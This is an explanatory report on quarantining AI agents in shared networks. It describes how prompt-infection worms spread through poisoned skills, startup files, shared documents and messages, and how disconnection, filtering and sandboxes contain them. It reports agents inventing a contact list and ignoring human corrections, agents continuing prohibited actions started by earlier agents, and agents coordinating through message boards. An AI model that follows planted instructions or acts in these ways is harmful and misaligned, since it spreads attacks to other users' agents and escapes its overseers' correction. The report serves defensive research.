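# Quarantine powers for central operators in networks of AI agents

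## What does it mean for a central operator to quarantine an AI agent?

A central operator quarantines an AI agent by temporarily disconnecting it from a service it shares with other agents, while leaving it a way to regain access. The operator does this to keep a fault or an attack in one agent from spreading to the rest. Payment systems have long had rules for cutting off a member in trouble, and so have clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyer and seller in financial trades and guarantee payment to each. AI agents now also depend on shared services, run by model companies, software platforms, marketplaces and payment firms.

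### Agents, links and hubs

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software tools. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again, with limited human input. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The report uses the term "harness" for the software around the model. The harness turns the model's text into actions, such as a file edit or a purchase, and feeds the results back. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

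A link between two agents is any channel through which one affects the other. Messages are the most obvious example. A shared file can also link agents, and the agent that reads it need not know which agent wrote it. Many agents may call the same tool, such as a translation service, so a fault in the tool affects them all. Agents at unrelated firms may also run on the same underlying model and inherit the same blind spots, even if they never communicate. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents across business functions. But the agents were still connected through documents, calendars and codebases, and coding tools were already starting teams of worker agents to handle parts of a job.

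A hub operator is an organisation that runs a service through which many participants (people, firms or agents) connect, and that can refuse them the service. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to find the cheapest running shoes in a given size and buy them. The agent sends a request to a model provider each time it plans a step, searches and orders through a marketplace, and pays through a payment network. Any of these companies could stop the purchase, but each sees a different part of it. The model provider sees the text that the agent reads and writes, the marketplace sees its searches and orders, and the payment network sees the amount and the payee.

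Some hubs already block agents. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Payment firms are building tools that could make blocking more selective. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Without that information, a bank might have to block the customer's card to stop a faulty agent.

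Shopping agents are still a small business. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, although 54% had used AI for some shopping task. Failures that require many shopping agents are therefore mostly a future problem. Agents that write code or do office work are already more widely used.

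### Four ways for a failure to spread

A language model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in something an agent will read. If the text also makes the agent pass the instructions on, the result is a prompt infection. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker slips an update into a popular shared tool. The tool still returns the expected data, but adds an instruction to forward a copy of the agent's working context to some address. Some agents follow the instruction. Others include it when they summarise the response for another agent, and it spreads until agents at dozens of organisations with no business relationship are following it. Experiments have shown that poisoned tool descriptions do work well against current agents.

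Errors can spread from one agent to another without an attacker. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look the list up, an agent running Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Using models from more than one company was not enough to stop the error.

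In a common-cause failure, agents fail together because they share a faulty part. This can look like contagion, but nothing passes between the agents. Even different models share faults. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (Some of that overlap is chance when a question has only a few possible wrong answers.) Disconnecting one failing agent does not help the others, so somebody has to repair or withdraw the shared part. An operator who sees fifty agents fail in the same minute cannot tell from the count alone whether one infected the rest or all fifty received the same bad update.

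In a feedback loop, every agent may be working as designed. For example, one electricity seller might cut its price slightly, causing many shopping agents to switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. Algorithmic trading contributed to something similar in the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. When there is no faulty agent to remove, an operator has to stabilize the whole market, for instance by requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

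### From slowing traffic to stopping everything

An operator's mildest option is to slow an agent down by limiting how many requests it may send. A stronger step is to remove a single permission, such as the right to make payments, and leave the others in place. The operator can also disconnect one agent, disconnect everything that one customer runs, or halt all activity on the service. The available options depend on choices made long before any incident. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms, recommends separate credentials for each type of agent. If ten agents log in with the same password, revoking it stops all ten.

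Acting on the whole customer can make sense because agents are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety each. An owner with ninety agents loses little when one is blocked. An agent may also have started sub-agents that keep running after an operator stops their parent. Closing the customer's account can stop all of these, but it also cuts off the customer's healthy agents.

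Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured the trade-off in a smart-home service. A planner agent supplied a schedule, and an assistant read it, answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. They corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then the corruption had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks, and seven bad lamp commands had gone through. The table gives averages per run for each response to that late alarm.

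| Response | Bad lamp commands after the alarm | Corrupted answers to users | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the flagged agent's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Pause every agent that the bad data reached | 0 | 0 | 10 |
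| Remove only the assistant's lamp permission | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it and stored the bad entry in its memory. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but idled an agent that had done nothing wrong. Tracing the bad data and pausing whatever it had reached did no better than stopping the whole team, because every answer from the assistant was already corrupt. Tracing did better only with an earlier alarm, when it saved about nine correct answers per run instead of none. Removing the lamp permission let the assistant keep answering, but nearly all its answers were still contaminated. The researchers had decided beforehand that the lamp needed protection and the answers did not, a choice that would look very different for a medical assistant.

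The system could trace the corruption because all the agents' messages, file reads and device commands passed through software that recorded them. A payment network has no such record of what an agent has read.

### Quarantine, circuit breakers and bans

Some commercial software already offers quarantine under that name. Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, a registry of a company's agents that lets administrators quarantine unsanctioned ones. Users cannot find a quarantined agent, and it cannot connect to other agents or to company resources. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, a quarantined agent stays visible but nobody can use it. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators investigate the agent and release it "after risk assessment and remediation".

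A permanent ban has no such route back. In Microsoft's administration centre, an administrator can reverse a block on an agent but can't undo a deletion, which also removes the agent's files. AI Village eventually banned o3 after it had spread invented information for months. An operator can reasonably impose a quarantine on weaker evidence than a ban, because a participant quarantined by mistake loses some time but keeps its place on the service.

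A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when some measure crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading. A circuit breaker is defined by its trigger, while a quarantine is defined by which agents the operator disconnects and how they return, so the two can overlap. Reid and colleagues imagine a marketplace that automatically suspends a group of pricing agents when their prices rise in step. This suspension is also a quarantine if the marketplace readmits the agents after checks.

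"Quarantine" has no settled meaning. Zhan and colleagues use "full quarantine" to mean reversibly pausing the affected agents but permanently withholding the outputs that the bad data reached.

### What quarantine needs in order to work

Quarantine needs detection, speed, coverage and safe reconnection. Detection is hard when a failure crosses company boundaries, because each company sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request or a strangely worded action. Zhan and colleagues assume an alarm is raised and study what happens next. Even so, in the typical late-alarm case across their seven workflow tests, the fault had already reached 48% of the tasks it would eventually reach.

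The smart-home test also shows how little time an operator can have to act. The first preventable bad lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. On a slow network, a stop order could take 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest site, leaving about five seconds to decide. No administrator reviews evidence that fast, so in such cases the first response has to be automatic, with human judgement afterwards.

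Coverage is the share of affected participants that a hub can detect and disconnect. It can fall short even inside one company's products. Microsoft warns that if an administrator sends Copilot Studio's quarantine command to an older "classic" chatbot, the system returns a success code but the chatbot stays available. Microsoft also says that blocking an agent built in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, removes the agent only from Copilot Chat. Networks that extend beyond a single company also have side channels, which are routes between participants that the hub did not intend or does not control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that containment has to consider both the agent and the network around it, and judges that the monitoring tools and agent firewalls proposed so far are not mature enough for confident use. The coverage needed depends on how many other participants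 each affected agent goes on to affect.

Reconnection means the checks and approvals by which a disconnected participant returns. Restarting an agent may not be enough, because an agent that keeps its old memory could resume the same error. In AI Village, agents kept returning to the imaginary list because of their stored memory and files, even after humans had corrected them. An operator can restore an earlier saved state, but has to know when the trouble began and loses any good work done since. After a common-cause failure, reconnection is pointless until somebody has repaired the shared part. FINOS tells firms to develop procedures for safely restoring isolated agents but doesn't specify what those procedures should test.

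### Who is in a position to disconnect

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In one tier, singular governance, one organisation is in charge of every agent and can disconnect any of them. Trust depends on knowing where each agent came from. An example is a company that manages its staff's agents through a registry such as Agent 365.

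Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, either negotiated by the members or set by a mediator such as a marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents, while the shared framework governs what passes between them and provides the basis for trust. A hub operator's authority to quarantine someone else's agent arises mainly under this form of governance, because the participants have accepted terms that can provide for it.

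Open environments have no central authority. Agents deal with unknown parties on the public internet, and an organisation can trust only what it can verify. It can stop its own agents and refuse connections from others, but it cannot make a third party do the same. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity services and large marketplaces, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for any disruption it caused by trying.

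The tier depends on which agent the operator is dealing with, so one online shop can be in all three at once. It can shut down its own stock-keeping agent at any time. It can suspend the account of a customer whose shopping agent has agreed to its terms. If an anonymous agent arrives through the public website, the shop can only refuse the visit, and the same agent may return a minute later under another name.

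## How do failures pass from one AI agent to another?

Hostile instructions and plain errors pass between AI agents through ordinary messages, stored memory, shared files, and the results one agent hands to the next. Since 2024, researchers have built laboratory versions of these channels and measured how many hops a failure travels, where a hop is one transfer from an affected agent to a new one. In each case, the spread depended on some link staying open, and a hub operator could have closed only some of those links.

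### The first AI worms

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a prompt infection that spread between email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant automatically indexed incoming mail and looked up old messages when it drafted new ones. An assistant could therefore retrieve a hostile email while drafting a reply, and the email could copy itself into the outgoing text. A company that ran both the mailbox and the assistant could have blocked this route by keeping strangers' mail out of the index, though the assistant would then have had fewer messages to draw on.

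In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), a compromised agent copied the hostile prompt directly into its messages to other agents. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues placed a doctored image in one agent's memory. The image made agents ignore their safety training, and it spread as they interacted in pairs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) concludes from *Agent Smith* that an attack lasts when it reaches an agent's memory. The one million agents mentioned in *Agent Smith*'s full title were simulated.

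In Morris II, the hostile email had no further effect once the assistant looked up different messages. Later experiments used software that people actually run and infections that survive a restart.

### A laboratory run by seven agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One managed the project, and the others searched the literature, wrote code, designed equipment, advised on chemistry, analysed data and operated a robot. Any agent could message any other. After two messages of normal work, the researchers sent a hostile instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They excluded the manager, whose orders carry authority, and the robot operator, which might have obeyed at once without passing anything on. The attack counted as successful if an agent told the robot to mix chemicals that would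 explode.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a written instruction to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having refused an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns other agents. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by counting how many harmless but odd requests the agents accepted.

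| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The written instructions reduced cooperation, but the vaccines did not measurably do so on average, so the "tax" in the title applies to some defences and not to security in general. With the later of the two GPT-4o versions, either instruction raised safe runs from 81% to 100%, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% under the passive instruction and 17% under the active one. The averages for safe runs have standard errors of two to three points, so the active vaccine's small lead over the instructions could be due to chance. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the instructions made explosions more common. The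 researchers acknowledge that accepting odd requests is a rough measure of how well agents work together.

Here the failure spread through messages, which the agents could send each other freely. The operator of the laboratory's software could have cut this connection, but the researchers did not test disconnecting any agents, and the timing would have been difficult. In one undefended run, the instruction went from the chemistry adviser to the coding agent, then to the manager, then to the robot operator. Disconnecting the adviser after its first message would not have stopped the spread. A filter searching for the original text would probably have missed the later messages, since the agents mostly reworded the instruction before passing it on.

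### Files that survive a restart

Many current agents keep standing instructions in text files, which the software loads at the start of every session. If an agent writes a hostile instruction into such a file, the software loads that instruction again each time the agent starts. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack OpenClaw, which is free software for running a personal agent on one's own computer and has more than 40,000 active instances. The researchers ran the unmodified software on an isolated test network.

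The experiment combined three routes into an agent with three harmful actions and five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The routes were a web page, a direct message from an infected agent, and a "skill", an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the instruction, carried out the harmful action after a restart and then passed the infection on. Overall, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, and skills were the most effective route at 82%.

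The researchers also ran 30 chains for each route and stopped each one at five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, and those that used a web page averaged 4.1. Those that used direct messages averaged only 3.0, because each model reworded the instruction and it gradually lost its authority. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the hostile text was still in the file after five restarts in every case.

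Skills were the most effective route, and they are also the easiest for a hub to close. ClawHub could withdraw the malicious skill so that other agents could no longer install it when infected agents recommended it. But withdrawal would not clean the agents that had already installed it. Only the messaging platforms could block spread through direct messages.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and then promote to others. The first setting was a team of six coding agents, one infected from the start. When the infected agent could message everyone, a message promoting AI dominance over humans took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could message only one colleague, the spread usually failed at the next hop.

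The second setting was a chain of up to ten hops. At each hop, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, and the software wiped both conversations before the next meeting, so the infection could survive only in the agents' files. Agents that saved the infectious text in the identity file, which the software loads automatically, infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up again.

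A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, even when researchers tried to develop new attacks against it. Written warnings did much less in the AgentWorm tests, where the strictest rules cut the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. The models and attacks differed, so the results are hard to compare. One likely reason for the gap is that in AgentWorm the warning and the hostile text could be in the same trusted file, and agents often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

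### Documents that people pass on

Failures can pass between agents that have no direct connection if their users share files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gave each simulated person a private assistant that could not message other assistants or read their memories. The assistants read and wrote documents only when their own users asked. One poisoned document could still put a hostile instruction into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then copied it into later documents for other people.

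The largest tests had 30 assistants, three poisoned documents and up to 60 time steps. The infection reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in chains of up to eight hops. Early in a run, each infected assistant infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This reproduction number fell below one as clean assistants ran out.

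The spread was uneven. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. A file-sharing service could have limited the spread more by withdrawing that document than by disconnecting most of the assistants. But if people also send files by email and chat, no single service can withdraw every copy.

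The main version of the attack also depended on an outside web service run by the attacker. Assistants tend to garble an instruction when they rewrite it, so the service restored a clean copy in each new document. Blocking assistants from reaching unapproved web addresses would cut off the service, and the instruction would then degrade each time it was passed on. An assistant's owner or the maker of its software could block these connections, but OpenClaw, which the researchers used, allows them by default.

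### Links that nobody planned

Agents that are supposed to work separately may still share a network. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for routes between agents in 14 public set-ups for testing them, after reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through message boards. In one set-up, mini-SWE-agent, separate runs joined the same default network, and the researchers could place fresh data in one run and read it from another. Turning off the receiving run's network closed the route. In another set-up, Harbor, each project had its own network and the same kind of read failed. The researchers supplied the address, so they established that the route existed but not that an agent would find it.

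They also tested what agents do with another agent's unsafe work. On 20 normal tasks, four models took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When the models were told to continue a task in which an earlier agent had already started something prohibited, the rate rose to 40–95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the models were asked directly for the harmful act. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe beginnings, and they did not let the behaviour spread on its own.

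If an operator replaces a disconnected agent and gives the replacement the old agent's full history so that it can finish the job, the replacement may also continue the failure.

### What happened when researchers cut a link

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, came closest to testing quarantine. They produced three-hop infections in each of three agent systems, which they did not name while the developers worked on fixes. They also produced a chain that crossed from one system to another through a shared chat channel. They then removed permissions from the agents in one system and observed what still worked. The table compares their results with other attempts to stop an infection.

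| What the researchers cut or reset | Did the infection stay in the agent? | Did it still spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging (Zha and Wang) | Yes | No |
| Writing to files (Zha and Wang) | No | Yes |
| Shell commands (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting changes to the computer (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No |
| Conversation history (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Yes, in files | Yes |

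Cutting off the agent's messaging contained the infection, but the hostile text remained in the agent's files, so it could have started spreading again once the agent was reconnected. Zha and Wang give no number of trials for this result, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it believable. A platform such as Slack or Telegram could make the same cut, even when the infection is spreading between agents from different makers. It would have to act quickly, because the agents in these tests ran on a schedule to check their tasks, and with short intervals the infection could reach every connected agent within minutes.

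Blocking shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, stopped the harmful actions in AgentWorm but barely affected the spread of the instruction. Agents still saved it in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would have seen nothing wrong with these agents.

The only built-in control that ended the AgentWorm infection was a sandbox, which confines the agent's actions to a temporary space and discards any changes afterwards. This seems to conflict with Zha and Wang's finding that an infection can spread without writing to files, but the two studies probably measured spread differently. Zhang and colleagues tested for spread in a fresh channel, after the infection should have been saved, so they would not have counted an agent that forwarded the text immediately without saving it.

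An agent's owner, not a hub, switches on the agent's sandbox. None of the 50 real OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had a sandbox enabled.

Resetting an agent's memory removes the infection from that agent but not from the documents it has written. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the next poisoned file can reinfect a reset assistant. The researchers did not test resets, but in their large tests an infection could lie dormant for more than 20 time steps and then resume from a document still in circulation. Cleaning one agent at a time may achieve little unless someone also finds the infected files.

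Treating every affected agent alike may also be a mistake. *INFA-Guard* (2026) proposes software that distinguishes agents that launch an attack from agents infected by it. The software stops the attackers from sending messages and restores the infected agents to a clean state. In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had received the warning sometimes cleaned infected agents unprompted, by persuading them to delete the hostile text from their files.

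### Errors that pass down a chain of work

Agents can also spread a failure just by passing bad results to other agents that rely on them. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives a worked example with 17 agents in a financial firm. An arrow runs from one agent to another whenever the second uses the first one's output, and there are 15 arrows in total. The paper's rule is to block any agent with a failed agent anywhere upstream of it.

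In the example, the agent that executes trades fails a test. Two agents use its output directly, one to monitor the firm's position limits and the other to calculate its exposure to trading partners. The rule blocks both. It then blocks the agent that sends alerts about breached limits, because that agent uses the position monitor, even though its other source is healthy. It also blocks two data-lookup agents and a report formatter further down the chain. That brings the total to six, and the other ten keep working.

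The paper proves that, when the arrows contain no loops, this rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure. The proof does not show how often errors actually travel that way. The simulation used no language models and no agent made a mistake, so the six agents stopped only because the rule blocked them. A real agent might notice a bad input and discard it, or might pass it on in a form that does little harm.

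The rule in this example also has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Three of the six blocked agents monitor the firm's risks. The rule stops the failed agent from trading, but it also switches off the position monitor and the breach alerts while the firm may still hold positions from that agent's trades. An operator would need another way to watch those positions, or an exception that lets the monitors run on data from another source.

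The rule also needs a complete map of which agents use whose output. A firm could keep one for its own agents, but a model provider or payment network would see only some of the links. Even within one workspace, a map can omit informal links. For example, no map would have listed AI Village's empty contact-list file as a dependency.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

Some features of these experiments make spread easier than in everyday use. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all the assistants in a run used the same model, so an attack tuned to one worked on all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that in real chat channels, the many unrelated messages make a hostile one less prominent, and people reading along might step in. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, their usual methods failed to produce an infection that kept spreading through posts. They had moderate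 success only by adding a conventional malicious script that overwrote the agent's identity file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread an infection but no evidence that any was very successful.

The attacks could also be expensive to develop. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find text that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and they warn against concluding that it is immune. According to the same paper, OpenAI has seen self-copying instructions emerge while training its own models against attacks, although the instructions had no effect outside simulated tools.

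Other features of the experiment may make the results understate how far attacks can spread. Many of the longest chains stopped only because the experiment ended or no clean agents remained. The attackers also fixed their text in advance, whereas a real attacker could change it after seeing which agents resisted.

The largest numbers in this field are projections. Zhang and colleagues project how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 agents if each contacted five others per cycle. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, between 37% and 58% of the agents would be infected at any time, depending on the model. The projection treats all agents as equally connected and assumes that a cleaned agent can be reinfected immediately. It also assumes that the success rate from a quiet test network would still hold. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent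 Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against assuming that success rates transfer from one experiment to another, and distinguishes between demonstrating a worm on real software under controlled conditions and showing that one has spread on the public internet.

The researchers also had advantages in detecting the infection that few hub operators would have. They knew which agent they had infected, and in most of the experiments they could read the other agents' private files afterwards to see where the infection had spread.

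## When does disconnecting some participants stop a spread?

A spread dies out when each affected agent goes on to affect fewer than one other on average. Disconnecting affected agents lowers that average by giving them less time to reach others. An operator can stop a spread without catching every affected agent, but the share it can miss may be very small.

### The arithmetic of containment

Suppose an affected agent affects b others per hour. The operator detects and disconnects a share c of affected agents, each after T hours. The rest stay active for L hours, until their owners clean them or they stop for some other reason. A disconnected agent affects bT others on average and a missed one affects bL, so the reproduction number is

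R = b[cT + (1 − c)L]

The formula assumes that an affected agent is equally likely to reach any other. It applies only to the early stage of a spread, when nearly every agent is still unaffected. The table gives some results for b = 2.

| Share disconnected | Time to disconnect | Time missed agents stay active | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 0.5 |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 0.975 |
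| 98% | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 1.45 |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 5.25 |
| 98% | Instant | 24 hours | 0.96 |
| 98% | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 0.97 |

An agent disconnected within 15 minutes affects 0.5 other agents on average, while one the operator misses affects 48. Missing two agents in a hundred is therefore enough to keep the spread going. Disconnecting the other 98 instantly would bring the overall average, R, back to just below one. Cleaning up the missed agents in half the time would have about the same effect.

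An outbreak can still be large when R is below one. It reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, counting the first, which is two agents at full coverage and 40 at 99%.

Some cases die out even when R is above one. At 98% coverage, if contacts happen at random times, only about 3% of first cases lead to a lasting spread, because the spread can grow only through an agent that the operator missed. An operator might therefore see thirty outbreaks die out and wrongly conclude that its quarantine works.

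First cases may also be more frequent than they seem. In Wu and colleagues' proposed model, first cases accumulate as agents make more decisions. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per decision has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million independent decisions.

### Estimating the numbers for AI agents

The values in the table are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Wu and colleagues use a similar formula, in which quarantine raises the rate at which agents stop being infectious. They warn that R has to be estimated for each deployment. A benchmark of how often one agent continues another's bad work measures only one input to R. It doesn't measure how often agents meet or how soon someone stops them.

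Contact rates alone vary widely. In the simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. An average over different models can also mislead. Suppose half the agents run on a model where each passes a failure to 1.5 others, half run on a model where each passes it to 0.1, and the two groups never interact. The failure still spreads through the first group, even though the overall average is 0.8, a level at which it would normally die out.

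Matsuoka splits the reproduction number, R, into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long an affected agent stays active, and the chances that the hostile content arrives, works and persists. Disconnecting an agent shortens its active time. Withdrawing an infected file lowers the chance of arrival, and locking an agent's startup files lowers the chance of persistence. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves R. An operator with mediocre detection could still contain a spread if owners had already made their agents harder to infect.

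Zhang and colleagues project that if owners of 40,000 OpenClaw agents clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, R would be far above one, between 21 and 32 depending on the model. They conclude that more frequent cleaning cannot contain the worm by itself. According to their equations, however, the spread would die out if owners cleaned between 67% and 81% of infected agents in every cycle. Individual owners are unlikely to manage this, but a hub operator that could recognise the infection might.

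### The cost of a late alarm

The formula assumes that the operator already knows what to look for, but a new failure spreads unnoticed at first. If the number of affected agents doubles every ten minutes, one case becomes 4,096 after two hours, or twelve doublings, and waiting another ten minutes adds 4,096 more.

A single purge at that point only delays the spread. If the operator disconnects 99% of the affected agents at once, about 41 remain. At the same rate of doubling, the number affected returns to its earlier level in 66 minutes. To stop the spread, the operator has to keep catching new cases fast enough to hold R below one.

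Slowing all agents down can help before anyone knows which are affected. If a limit on messages to new contacts slowed the spread tenfold, cases would double every 100 minutes, and two hours of delay would turn one case into two or three. The growth would still be exponential, so the limit only gives operators more time to find the cause.

### What it would have taken to stop an internet worm

In July 2001 Code-Red, a program that copied itself between web servers, infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what would have been needed to contain it. In the simulation, each infected computer tried ten random internet addresses per second and infected any vulnerable machine it found. The researchers called a defence fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable computers after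 24 hours.

They compared two defences, at first assuming that every computer on the internet took part. With blacklisting, computers ignored all traffic from addresses known to be infected. This was fully effective if the system reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. With content filtering, computers dropped any traffic that contained the worm's code. The system had two hours to react, because recognising one copy was enough to block every copy.

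The 20-minute limit agrees with the formula above. At ten attempts per second, an infected computer found a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, so b was about three per hour. With full coverage, R equals bT, which reaches one when T is 20 minutes.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. To keep a worm that made 100 infection attempts per second from reaching 10% of vulnerable computers, blacklisting had to take effect within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to take effect within about two minutes.

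The researchers then let only some networks filter, with a two-hour reaction time. When the customer networks of 75% of the internet's network operators (thousands of operators) took part, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. When only the 40 largest internet providers took part, it infected fewer than 5%, because most traffic crossed their networks.

But even the 100 largest providers could not contain the worm that made 100 attempts per second. Although they covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable computers and reacted in less than a second, the worm still reached at least 18% of those computers through the unfiltered paths.

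Slow repairs made such gaps more dangerous. After Code-Red, most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw. If missed agents stayed active that long in the earlier example, an operator that disconnected the rest within 15 minutes could miss only about seven in 10,000 and still stop the spread.

Disconnecting an AI agent corresponds to blacklisting, and blocking a known text or withdrawing a malicious add-on corresponds to filtering. Filtering should again give an operator more time to respond when the copies stay identical, as with an add-on from a marketplace. But Moore and colleagues point out that filtering is no better than blacklisting if every copy of a worm looks different. Agents often reword what they pass on, so an operator may have to find and disconnect infected agents one by one.

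### Well-connected agents

Real agents have some regular contacts and never meet most others, so random contact is only a convenient assumption. Percolation theory studies when such a network stays connected and when it breaks into pieces. Each agent is a dot, each contact is a line, and the lines along which the failure would not pass are removed. An outbreak reaches every agent still connected to its starting point. In a randomly wired network, if agents keep fewer than one line each on average, the network consists of small fragments. Above one, a single large piece appears that contains a sizeable share of all agents. The point at which it appears is the percolation threshold.

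Removing agents at random thins out the lines evenly. If agents have two remaining lines on average, an operator would have to remove half of all agents to break up the large piece. An operator who targets the best-connected agents can break it up by removing far fewer. Suppose 990 agents have two contacts each and ten have 200 each, wired at random, and the failure passes along every line. The ten hold half of all line ends, so a failure that follows a line reaches one of them about half the time, and from there it can reach 200 others. Without the ten, the remaining agents have about one contact each and the network breaks into fragments. An operator who removed ten agents at random would miss all ten well-connected agents about nine times out of ten.

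Networks of AI agents seem to have this uneven shape. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) mapped who commented on whose posts among 39,924 accounts on Moltbook. The median account had received comments from six others, and the most popular from 1,031. A core of 0.9% of accounts held a large share of the connections. The network stayed mostly in one piece when the researchers removed accounts at random, but broke up when they removed the best-connected ones, especially those that commented on many others.

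*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.875) on Moltbook between how actively an agent comments and how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. An operator could therefore rank agents by comment activity to easily find those that often link others, without reading the comments.

Neither study measured a spreading failure, and the maps leave out some contacts because an agent can read a post without commenting on it. Other features of these networks would slow a spread. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that agents cluster into communities more than chance would predict. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) found the same among 626 agents using the Pilot Protocol, which lets agents connect to each other directly. Two contacts of the same agent were about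 47 times more likely to be connected than in a random network, and only 66% of the agents belonged to the largest connected group. Tight clusters slow a spread because many of an affected agent's contacts already have the failure.

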